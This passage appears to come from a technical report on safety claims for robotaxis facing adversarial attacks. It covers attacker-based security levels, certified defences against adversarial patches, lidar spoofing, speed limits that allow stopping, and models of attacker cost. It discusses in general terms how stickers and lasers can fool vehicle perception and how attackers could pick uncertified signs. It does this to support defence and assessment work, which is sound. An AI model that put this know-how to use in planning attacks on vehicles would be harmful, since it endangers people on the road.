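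There is little guidance on how to do this. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues found in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (2023) that the standard mentions updates only in a side note about threat scenarios. They propose that the developer check every new weakness against the attacks already in the analysis. If a known attack could use the weakness, the developer rates that attack again. If none could, the original analysis overlooked a threat and needs a new entry.

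Grimm and colleagues also criticise the standard for allowing incident response to begin only as part of handling a known vulnerability. An incident may well come first. The taxis could run a stop sign for days before anyone finds the sticker, and the operator should not have to understand the pattern before rerouting them.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that searches Twitter for posts about an attack, measures how much attention they attract, and automatically adjusts the standard's weights to change the attack's rating. In its example, reprogramming an engine controller, the standard's low rating for physical attacks was misleading because people mostly did the reprogramming physically. When the search was restricted to recent posts, the preferred method had shifted to the car's diagnostic socket. The rating therefore follows changes in interest,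 but it also depends on how far back the analyst searches.

Oberti and colleagues designed the framework for tampering that the vehicle's owner approves, such as disabling an exhaust filter, which people discuss openly. They leave the weights for outside attackers unchanged because social media contains little about those attackers, so the framework would not help with stickers on stop signs. They also plan to filter out fake posts, which attackers could use to poison the data.

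For the taxis, a simpler routine would probably work better. Every week, an engineer would look for new attack papers and printable patterns and test them on the current software. The search has to include academic work, because much of what is known about stickers and lidar spoofing comes from it. Under *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation manual, evaluators at the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis need to know only what appears in sources such as security mailing lists and bulletins. At the three higher levels, they must also search conference proceedings and university theses. An evaluator working at the lower levels could therefore miss an attack that had been public for a year.

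### Choosing the attacker first

Attack potential starts from an attack and asks how much effort it takes. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 works in the other direction. The engineer chooses the type of attacker to keep out, and each type has a security level with a list of requirements. Braband summarises the levels:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or unintended misuse |
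| 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, system-specific skills, moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, system-specific skills, high motivation |

A German railway guideline from 2015, which Braband also describes, contains a rule for choosing the level. The assessors first rate the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker. They deliberately do not rate what a successful attack would require. A table then gives the provisional security level, PSL:

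| Know-how | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If several types of attacker are realistic, the highest level counts. The final level, SL, can be one step lower:

SL = PSL − max{ORT, NAC, POT}

Each of the three variables is 0 or 1. ORT is 1 if the attacker must be on site, NAC is 1 if investigators could trace and identify the attacker, and POT is 1 if the attack has little or no effect on safety. The guideline reserves the strictest treatment for a remote, untraceable attack that endangers people.

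Take an organised group that wants to stop the taxis and has medium resources and system-specific know-how. Its provisional level is 3. The group has to visit the stop signs (ORT = 1), can put up stickers at night without being identified (NAC = 0) and endangers people (POT = 0):

SL = 3 − max{1, 0, 0} = 2

If cameras identified the group, NAC would also be 1, but the level would stay at 2 because the rule allows only one deduction.

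The deduction for location is hard to justify on a road, because anyone may stand next to a stop sign, whereas a stranger beside a railway signal is usually trespassing. Without the deduction, the taxis would need level 3, which seems more sensible for this group.

The rule has one clear advantage over attack potential. Publishing a sticker pattern doesn't change the group's resources or skills, so the required level stays at 3. It affects only whether the taxis still meet that level, which is what an assessor should check.

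The requirements attached to the levels would not settle that question. They were written for industrial control systems and fall into seven groups, including authentication, data confidentiality and restricted data flow. A camera can misread a sticker without any unauthorised access, so a taxi could meet the requirements for level 4 and still drive through the junction. The railway guideline also leaves availability at level 1 by default because it matters little to railway safety, but a taxi that stops in fast traffic because it detects a phantom wall is dangerous. A version for roads would need its own requirements for perception, with test results for each level.

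Braband anticipates the complaint that the rule concentrates on the attacker and neglects particular scenarios. He suggests choosing the level first and then checking each scenario in a conventional risk matrix. If the matrix rates a threat to safety as intolerable, the assessors may have chosen the wrong level. But one of the matrix's two scales is likelihood, so the check requires the estimate that the rule was designed to avoid.

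### Who is responsible for stronger attackers

The design basis threat, used in nuclear security, is a more developed counterpart to Braband's idea that the operator and the safety authority should choose the attacker. The state describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their weapons, equipment and any help from inside. The operator builds its defences to match, and mock attackers can test them in exercises. The state is responsible for dealing with stronger attackers. American rules, for example, do not require a reactor's operator to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States.

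The arrangement suits nuclear sites because there are few of them and the state has police, intelligence services and an army to deal with attackers who exceed the bound. The state can also keep the details of the threat secret. The operator gets a fixed standard to meet, and an inspector can see whether the mock attackers got through.

No authority currently fills that role for driverless vehicles. NHTSA's voluntary guidance does not state how strong an attacker the vehicle must withstand. Under UN Regulation 155, an authority approves new vehicle types, and an annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider. But the manufacturer writes the risk assessment, so it strongly influences how capable the attackers are assumed to be. The police and the road authority look after the signs but are not responsible for how a detector classifies them.

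A regulator could specify which attacks the taxis must withstand and which the police must handle. It might require the taxis to withstand any sticker that three experts could develop in six months with a copy of the software, and leave roadside laser attacks to the police. Taxi companies would then compete under the same rule, and the public could see who was responsible for which attack. But after the first laser attack, the regulator would have to explain why it had licensed vehicles that it knew could not withstand one. That prospect may discourage regulators from specifying the division at all.

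The limit would also be harder to keep secret than in the nuclear industry, because every manufacturer, supplier and outside assessor would need to know it, and it would probably leak. Publishing it would show attackers how much effort they needed to exceed it. Publication still seems the better choice, since attackers can learn a good deal by experimenting anyway and an assessor can't check a claim against a limit that nobody may discuss.

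### Two versions of the claim

Real attackers will not keep to the limits a safety claim assumes, so a claim about a bounded attacker can never show that the total risk is acceptable. It can still be worth making. Most of the people who have damaged robotaxis used whatever was at hand, and a fleet that withstands printed attacks has removed one cheap and repeatable way to cause a crash, although the same people could still unscrew a road sign.

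How well the claim does on the four tests depends on its wording. It can give a rating, such as "sticker attacks have very low feasibility." Or it can describe a trial, such as "three experts with six months, a copy of the detector and a test vehicle cannot make a sticker that hides a stop sign on more than 1% of approaches."

The rating is hard to refute. Before anyone has made a sticker, no observation can contradict an estimate that making it would take five months. The points are also ordinal, so adding them has the same weakness as multiplying Braband's scores, and a total of 27 does not correspond to any measurable physical quantity. The trial, by contrast, has a clear result, because the experts either produce such a sticker or fail.

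Both versions are available before release, but the trial is slow. A developer who retrains the detector every month has to test each new detector, but can't wait six months each time. The experts would have to work continuously and try their best stickers on every release, which is weaker evidence than a full attempt against that release.

Two assessors could easily disagree about the rating, as the range of methods shows. They would more easily agree on whether a sticker worked in the trial, but they might still disagree about whether the experts were good enough or tried hard enough, particularly if the developer paid the experts. Stating the experts' access, hours and previous results in advance would reduce that disagreement but not eliminate it.

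Publication is the hardest test for the rating, because it can make an accurate rating wrong within a day. The trial claim lasts longer, since the taxis should withstand any published sticker designed by a team within the bound. If such a sticker works, the claim was false. A working sticker from a stronger team would not contradict the claim as worded, but anyone could then print it. The developer should therefore state in advance that any published sticker that works on the taxis ends the claim, whoever made it.

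## Claiming a worst case that no attacker can exceed

If three experts spend six months trying to hide a stop sign from the taxis and fail, they have shown only that those three could not do it. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has tried. The developer defines a set of attacks, such as every change to a picture that stays inside one small square, and proves that none of them changes the output. Researchers call this proof a certificate, and it requires no estimate of the attacker's skill or time. Studying the defence doesn't help an adaptive attacker who stays inside the set, whereas it helped attackers break the uncertified defences for images and lidar.

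A developer can also accept that perception will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm, for example by making the taxis drive slowly enough to stop within the distance known to be clear.

### How double masking works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certified image classifiers against stickers. The attacker knows the whole defence and may print anything on one square patch and place it anywhere in the picture. The defence masks part of the picture, runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other positions, without trying to recognise the patch. At least one mask must hide the whole patch, although nobody knows which.

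The masks have to overlap enough that no patch can stick out from behind all of them. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step s between masks and the width m of each mask are:

s = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the area. With six positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64, which gives 36 masks that each hide 8% of the picture. The defence then takes up to three steps:

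1. It runs the classifier once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every one of the 36 masks on top. If all 36 results match the minority label, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label survives, it outputs the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The label might be "speed limit" under 35 masks and "stop" under the one that hides the sticker. Adding a second mask to the image with the hidden sticker should not change its label, so the defence outputs "stop".

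The certificate comes from a check that the developer runs beforehand on a clean picture with a known label. If the classifier is right under all 666 pairs of masks (counting each mask paired with itself), no patch in the set can make the defence wrong on that picture. If every mask in step 1 gives the same label, that label must be correct, because one of the masks hides the patch and leaves a clean masked picture. A minority label that survives step 2 must also be correct, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The defence cannot reach step 3 with a wrong majority, because the mask that hides the patch would have given a correct minority label, and that label would have survived step 2.

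Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best version labelled 83.9% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a 2% patch. On a sample of 500 pictures, the certified share fell from 63.2% for one 2% patch to 45.8% for two 1% patches. That matters for road signs because Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on their stop sign.

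### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test pictures, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for individual pictures in use. A taxi has only the picture from its camera, which may already contain a patch. If the patch changes the label, the label with the patch visible differs from the label with the patch hidden, so the picture fails the check and gets no certificate.

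*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by using up to four masks at once. It certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. The share drops to 15.6% if every patched version of a picture must also get a certificate. The certificate only guarantees that the label is the one the classifier would give without the patch, and that label may be wrong.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better figure, 75.5% against a 2% patch, after a single round of masking. It proves that k masks hide each possible patch, but this doesn't protect the vote that follows. When the labels disagree, the defence outputs a label that appears exactly k times or, if there is none, the majority label. An attacker might design a patch that leaves one more masked picture with the correct label, so that this label appears k + 1 times. The defence would then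 output the majority label, which could be wrong. An assessor should ask for a proof that rules this out before treating the 75.5% as certified.

A taxi also has to detect the sign before it can classify it, and detectors are harder to certify than classifiers. In *ObjectSeeker* (2022), 68.0% of the objects in a standard test set could not be hidden by any square patch covering 1% of the picture, provided the patch was far from the object. The 68.0% doesn't apply to a sticker on the sign itself.

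Later work has not made detector certificates practical for vehicles. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet work for large detection models. The object-detection problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses a much reduced version of YOLOv2, an old detector. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same problem used 52 × 52-pixel images, while a 1920 × 1080 camera frame has 767 times as many pixels.

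Speed is less of an obstacle in segmentation, where a network gives every pixel a label such as road, car or person. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a network whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For each pixel, the top label's lead over the second gives a minimum change an attacker would need to change that label. The calculation assumes the attacker uses a limited total change to flip the easiest pixels, and certifies the rest. On street scenes it certified 81.8% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds. A rival method that runs the network on many noisy copies of the image certified 83.1% but took about a minute.

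The budget is far too small to cover a sticker. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it allows a total change of 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by half the full range in all three colours has a size of:

√(400 × 3 × 0.5²) = 17.3

That is 173 times the budget. The certificate covers faint changes across the whole picture, which are hard to make from outside the camera. For patches, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a defence that guarantees the correct label for 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the picture.

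| Defence | Attacks in the set | Certified | Time per picture | Distance driven at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | One square patch of 2% | 62.1% of pictures | 0.67 s | 11 m |
| Zhou and colleagues | One square patch of 2% | 39.5% of pictures | 2.4 s | 41 m |
| Massena and colleagues | Faint changes anywhere | 81.8% of pixels | 0.1 s | 1.7 m |

The times come from different hardware. The first is for running the defence, while the 2.4 seconds is the average time per picture to check certificates, calculated from 34 hours for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. PatchCleanser can run in 0.08 seconds with fewer masks, but then certifies only 44.3% of pictures.

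Certified lidar defences often classify many small random samples of the points and take a majority vote. The vote is safe as long as most samples contain no false points. Suppose the lidar returns 10,000 real points and each sample contains 16 points. If an attacker adds 200 false points, 73% of the samples are clean. If the attacker adds 6,000, as in the nine-lidar study, only about 1 in 1,800 is clean. *Plug-and-Play Reweighting for Resilient Collaborative Decision-Making in Connected Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises such methods for the amount of computation they need and their restrictive assumptions about the attack.

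### What a 2% patch is on the road

An attacker buys stickers in centimetres, whereas the certificate measures them as a share of the picture. For a flat square facing the camera:

Patch share = (side × focal length in pixels ÷ distance)² ÷ total pixels

The following figures assume a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a picture of 1920 × 1080 pixels.

| Patch | Distance | Side in the picture | Share of the picture | Within a 2% limit? |
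|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m sticker | 30 m | 20 pixels | 0.02% | Yes |
| 0.3 m sticker | 3 m | 200 pixels | 1.9% | Just |
| 2 m poster | 30 m | 133 pixels | 0.9% | Yes |
| 2 m poster | 10 m | 400 pixels | 7.7% | No |

By this measure, a 2% certificate is large. It covers the sticker until the taxi is three metres away, and the poster until the taxi is about 20 metres away.

But many systems crop the picture to the sign before classifying it, as Eykholt and colleagues did. On a stop sign 0.75 metres wide, a 0.3-metre sticker covers 16% of a tight crop, whatever the distance. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% against one covering 25%, so the share for a 16% patch is probably between those figures. A developer who quotes a 2% certificate should therefore say whether the patch covers 2% of the full picture or of the crop.

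A traffic-sign classifier might do better than these figures suggest, because it has far fewer than 1,000 classes. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The developer still has to measure the rate on its own signs, because results on ImageNet photographs are not evidence about signs on the road.

Some attacks remain outside the set at any patch size. A certificate for camera patches doesn't cover a laser aimed at the lidar or the removal of a sign.

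### The scenes without a certificate

Each certificate covers only one picture, and an attacker can choose scenes that have no certificate. If the taxis' area has 10,000 stop signs and one picture represents each, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet would leave 3,790 signs without a certificate. A rate of 96.4% would still leave 360, and the sticker campaign in the earlier example needed only 20 signs.

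An attacker with a copy of the classifier and a photograph of each junction can run the developer's own 666 checks and list the signs that fail. Better certificates shorten the list but don't reduce the harm at the signs still on it, so a developer who multiplies the expected harm by 40% has again assumed that the attacker picks junctions at random.

This objection is strong, but the certificate still has value. An attacker may be unable to exploit a picture that has no certificate. PatchCleanser couldn't certify 37.9% of ImageNet pictures, but that figure includes the 16.1% that it labelled wrongly even without a patch. The other 21.8% might withstand every real sticker, because the defence can work on pictures that fail the check.

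The taxi also sees each sign more than once. If each of five views has a 62.1% chance of being certified, the earlier formulas for repeated chances give a 99.2% chance that at least one is certified, which helps against hidden signs. Ruling out a false sign would require all five to be certified, and the chance of that is only 9%. These formulas also assume the views are independent, which they aren't, and an attacker would look for a sign where one tree or shadow keeps all five views from being certified.

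The developer can answer the objection better by specifying which scenes the claim covers. Taxis drive in a mapped area, so the developer could photograph every stop sign from each approach, run the check, and attach the list of certified signs to the safety case. At uncertified signs, the taxis could stop because the map shows a sign there. The claim would then cover a fixed list of places, and the attacker would gain nothing by choosing among them. The claim would still depend on the photographs, because rain, low sun or a parked van would produce an image that nobody has checked.

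### Driving slowly enough to stop

Limits on harm start from the physics of the vehicle. A taxi that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

Stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

In the roadside experiment by Sato and colleagues, the laser hid a pedestrian from the detector almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away. Suppose a taxi first detects the pedestrian at that distance, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

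| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed when it reaches the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 11 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 39 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 36.7 m | 55 km/h |

At 49 km/h or less, the taxi stops in time even if the laser hides the pedestrian at every distance beyond 20 metres. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the neural network, and an assessor can check the braking on a track. But the 20-metre figure came from one experiment with one device. If a better laser hides the pedestrian until the taxi is 10 metres away, the safe speed falls to about 32 km/h.

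A stricter rule avoids relying on that figure. The taxi never drives too fast to stop within the distance its sensors have confirmed to be clear, and an empty list of objects doesn't count as confirmation. Lidar can confirm that the road ahead is clear when its pulses return from the road surface, because an object in the way would have blocked them. An attack that floods the lidar removes the returns from the road as well as those from the pedestrian, so the confirmed distance shrinks and the taxi slows down.

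The rule fails if an attacker can imitate returns from an empty road. That would have been plausible on the old VLP-16 but is harder on lidars with random timing. The developer has replaced the broad assumption that the detector finds pedestrians with a much narrower one that an assessor can test.

Stopping distance helps less with a hidden stop sign. The road ahead of the taxi may be clear while a car approaches from the side, perhaps behind a building. To limit the harm through speed alone, the taxis would have to slow down at every junction where they couldn't see the crossing traffic.

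### Sensors that must agree

The laser in these examples fools only the lidar, so the developer may want to check the lidar's output against the camera's. How much this helps depends on what the taxi does when the two conflict.

| Rule | To hide a pedestrian, the attacker must fool | To cause a needless stop, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if camera or lidar reports an obstacle | Both | Either one |
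| Brake only if both report it | Either one | Both |
| Brake if two of camera, lidar and radar report it | Two | Two |

No rule for two sensors makes both attacks hard. Adding a third sensor makes both hard, provided that each sensor can detect the obstacle alone and that no single attack affects two of them. The second condition is questionable, because *Plug-and-Play Reweighting* describes attacks that corrupt camera and lidar data together to exploit how the software combines them.

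### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driver-assistance systems. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car on the road followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following RSS in the same lane do not collide.

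Roughly, the gap between two cars in one lane must be at least the stopping distance of the car behind minus that of the car in front. If both travel at 60 km/h and brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the distance the car behind travels before it starts braking. For a taxi that reacts in half a second, that is 8.3 metres.

The proof concerns how cars move and how their controllers act. It requires the position and speed of the car in front, so the taxi can't apply the rule to a car that a laser has hidden. A taxi can therefore follow RSS perfectly for every object on its own list and still drive into something that isn't on the list. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines whether safety controllers can keep a vehicle safe once the defences in perception have failed.

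RSS is still useful in the argument because, if the proof covers the controller, the assessor can concentrate on whether the distances are right. A developer could combine RSS with the rule about confirmed distance by treating the end of the confirmed road as a stationary car.

### Needless stops

All these limits make the taxi slow down when its perception is uncertain, so an attacker can stop it by creating uncertainty, much as the phantom wall stopped the test vehicle. Xiang and colleagues object to alert-only defences for the same reason, since an attacker can trigger the alert constantly and a driverless car has nobody to take over. However, alerts are easier to certify. On ImageNet, an alert-only defence reached 74.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

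Stronger detectors may make phantoms more effective. *ATLAS* (2026) simulated lidar attacks on recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset and found that stronger detectors handled missing points better but were more vulnerable to injected ones. A developer who chooses a detector for its resistance to hiding attacks should also test it against phantoms.

A sudden stop can also cause a crash. If a taxi at 60 km/h brakes hard for a phantom obstacle, a human driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 25 metres before braking. A driver following more closely than that will hit the taxi if both cars brake equally hard. Under RSS, the short gap would be the following driver's mistake, but a safety case has to include the injuries regardless of fault.

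The developer can make the attack less rewarding by slowing the taxi gradually when its sensors disagree. At 10 km/h the taxi needs only about two metres to stop, so it could creep forward until short-range sensors showed whether the obstacle was real. A phantom would then delay the passengers instead of blocking the street until the laser was turned off. This works only if the short-range sensors are hard to fool from the roadside, and gradual braking is the wrong response when the obstacle is real and close.

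Run-time certificates have a similar drawback. If a taxi slowed down for every image that MRCert couldn't certify against a 2% patch, and the ImageNet rate held, it would slow down for about 60% of images even without an attacker.

### Testing three worst-case claims

Each approach can lead to a claim that an assessor could refute before release.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would end it |
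|---|---|---|
| No single square patch covering up to 16% of the cropped picture changes the label of any sign photograph on the attached list | One such patch that works on a listed photograph | A retrained classifier, or a published attack that uses two patches |
| The taxi never drives faster than it can stop within the distance confirmed clear | One track test under attack in which it does | A device that imitates returns from an empty road |
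| Fooling one sensor can neither hide a pedestrian nor stop the taxi for more than ten seconds | One test in which it does either | A single device that fools two sensors |

Assessors are most likely to agree about the patch claim, because two assessors who run the same checks on the same photographs get the same list. They should also check the proof and the code, given the question about CertMask's vote. The claims about distance and sensors need track tests, and assessors may disagree about how many attacks to try. A proof about the controller doesn't remove that problem, because the attacker acts on the sensors.

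Assessors are most likely to disagree about the set of attacks. Nobody can prove that real attackers will use only one square patch or one laser, so the developer has to defend the chosen set with evidence about what people have built. A new sticker pattern inside the set doesn't affect the patch claim, which makes the claim far more durable than a rating of attack potential. If somebody publishes an attack outside the set, the proof remains correct, but the safety case can no longer rely on it to cover every known attack on the taxis. The developer should plan for this in the claim by stating the speed limit or restricted area that will apply until somebody has certified the taxis against the larger set.

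## Claiming that an attack costs too much

If no certificate covers an attack, the developer may still be able to argue that the attack costs too much for almost anyone to attempt. Attacker cost means everything an attacker must spend or risk to succeed, including money, time, skill and the chance of being caught. The developer can estimate this cost without guessing how often people will attack.

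### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a component by its mean time to failure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for an equivalent for deliberate attacks. Time is a poor scale for them, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They replaced it with the effort that attackers spend, so that a system has a mean effort to breach. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance that the system withstands an effort of e is:

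R(e) = P(E > e)

Effort includes money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. It also includes work done away from the target, such as months spent working on a copy of the taxis' detector before putting up a sticker.

To estimate the chance of a breach next year, a taxi operator needs to know how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend during the year. Both the breaches and the effort are random, so Littlewood and colleagues call this a doubly stochastic process. They model only the breaches and treat the effort as given, partly because the effort spent over time is hard to discover and differs between applications. More importantly, resistance to a stated effort seems to them a natural property of the system, whereas an average over everything attackers might do also describes the attackers. Similarly, they argue that how often a nuclear reactor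 needs its protection system should not affect judgements of how reliably the system works when needed.

The simplest model assumes that each extra unit of effort has the same chance of producing a breach. With μ for the mean effort:

R(e) = e^(−e/μ)

The rule of three then applies to effort as it did to miles. If three experts each spend six months trying to hide a stop sign and fail, their 18 person-months of work put the 95% lower bound on the mean effort needed at about six person-months. But an attack can succeed with less effort than the mean. If the mean is six person-months, someone who spends one month has a 15% chance of success, and if ten people each do so independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 81%.

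Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether the rate is constant. Attackers try their best ideas first, which lowers their chance of success as they go on, but they also learn from failures, which raises it. The two effects might cancel out, but the researchers left that question to experiments.

### Experiments with invited attackers

*On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) described a pilot experiment to see whether such data could be collected. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reported two experiments on measuring effort and reward. The experimenters gave people permission to attack a computer system and recorded what they did, according to Jonsson's thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996). The attackers in the experiment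 behind *Security intrusion process* (1997) were undergraduates.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divide attacks into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. They expect few successes while attackers are learning or inventing new methods, and many more in the standard phase. In that phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if the breach rate were constant. Jonsson is more cautious in the thesis, calling such a distribution "not improbable".

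These results are of limited help to a taxi developer. An adaptive attacker who designs a new sticker is in the innovative phase, where the experiments don't support assuming a constant breach rate. The students also produced enough breaches to analyse, whereas a developer hopes to see none. Littlewood and colleagues had recommended starting with systems of modest security because very secure ones would yield too few breaches to study.

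*Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, by Deswarte and Kaâniche, describes a 13-month trial on a working network of 700 users and 300 machines. Software mapped how an insider could take over other accounts and calculated the mean effort to reach full control. Each weakness had a weight of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, depending on how hard it was to exploit. Deswarte and Kaâniche acknowledge that the weights were arbitrary and wanted data from real attacks. The calculation can show that a network has become easier to attack since last month, but not how many hours or dollars an attacker needs.

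### Measuring the cost with a reward

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost, in money, for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. The manufacturer offers a reward for each new vulnerability reported and repairs it. When the reports stop, the cost to break should be at least the reward, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would have claimed the reward. A competitor can establish an upper limit by buying one working exploit, since a criminal could have bought it for the same price. To avoid overpaying, the manufacturer can start with a low reward and raise it gradually.

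The taxi developer could offer $50,000 for any printed sticker that hides a stop sign on more than 1% of approaches. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that such an attack is expensive only if capable people tried and had access to the detector and a taxi. The developer would need to make a new offer each time it retrained the detector. Attackers who copy a published method pay nothing to develop it, whatever the size of the reward.

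Brokers already buy attacks on phones. *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog by lucavauda, reports that one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. Even a reliable price measures only the difficulty of an attack. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes difficulty from risk, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries.

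Schechter suggests that a system which costs $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That assumption matters more than the main claim for a fleet of identical taxis, because an attacker may be able to reuse one attack on many of them.

### One attack or a thousand

An attacker pays once to develop a method and again each time it is used:

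Cost per attack = development cost ÷ number of uses + cost of each use

Suppose a sticker costs $50,000 to develop and $50 to print and put up. The developer claims that no attack costs less than $10,000.

| Who attacks | Cost per attack | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, once | $50,050 | Yes |
| The designer, 1,000 times | $100 | No |
| Someone using the published pattern | $50 | No |

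The claim holds for up to five uses, at $10,050 each, and fails at the sixth. Mean effort to breach doesn't show this because Littlewood and colleagues count only the first breach from each vulnerability, though they mention that many further breaches may follow with little effort.

The developer also has to say what the costs include. Two assessors who accept the same $10,000 threshold can reach opposite verdicts if only one counts the attacker's working hours.

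| Part of the cost | What it covers for a sticker | How to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Computing, printing, test signs | Receipts |
| Time | Design, travel, putting it up | Hours at a stated wage |
| Skill | Knowledge of neural networks | Fee for hiring an expert |
| Access | A copy of the detector, a vehicle to test on | Purchase price, if anyone sells them |
| Risk of arrest | The visit to the sign | Chance of arrest × value of the penalty |

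The $50 figure leaves out the risk of arrest. If an arrest is as bad for the attacker as losing $50,000, that risk would add $375 to each use at the arrest rate for laser strikes on aircraft (0.75%), or $2,000 at the rate for objects thrown at cars (about 4%). It would then be most of the cost of using a published sticker, although it is the hardest part to measure. It also limits a lone attacker, who at 0.75% per use would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of using 1,000 stickers without being arrested.

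### Limiting the number of uses

The developer can raise the cost per attack by making a method stop working soon after its first use. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, analyse a thief who uses the same exploit on one victim after another. If each use has a chance q of exposing the method and leading to a repair, the thief gets 1/q uses on average. Spreading the development cost over that number gives:

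Cost per attack = development cost × q + cost of each use

To keep the sticker's cost above $10,000 per attack, q must be about 20%, which means the exploit is repaired after five uses on average. In Schechter and Smith's model, doubling q also halves the profit the thief can expect from the exploit.

The formula assumes that the repair arrives before the next attack. Schechter and Smith also consider thieves who attack many targets at once, before anyone can distribute a repair, and they leave q out of the formula for that case. At 15 minutes a sign, one person could put stickers on six signs in an hour and a half, while Waymo's corrected software for school buses took 44 days. Rerouting the taxis around one altered sign wouldn't protect them at the next, so the developer would need a temporary measure for the whole fleet, such as stopping wherever the map shows a stop sign. q also makes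 no difference to people who copy a published pattern, because they have no development cost to recover.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

There is good evidence that costs deter attackers, at least on the internet. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asks why most internet users come to no apparent harm in a given year although so many attacks would work on them. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. A criminal who attacks on a large scale has to make a profit on average, and many attacks that work on particular victims would lose money overall.

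Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Spam is scalable, but attacks that require physical proximity are not. This favours the taxi developer, because somebody has to visit every sign and place every laser.

Two other obstacles that Herley describes mostly don't apply to attacks on vehicles. The first is finding the few victims worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a cybercriminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. An attacker looking for the taxis can recognise them from across the street, and they all run the same software. The second is turning access into money, which someone who only wants a taxi to crash doesn't need to do.

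Herley limits his argument to crime for profit and accepts that it is appropriate to defend against every attack when a system needs very high assurance. A driverless fleet is arguably such a system. Herley also explains why the average internet user escapes harm, but a safety case has to count everyone who is harmed.

### Where to set the threshold

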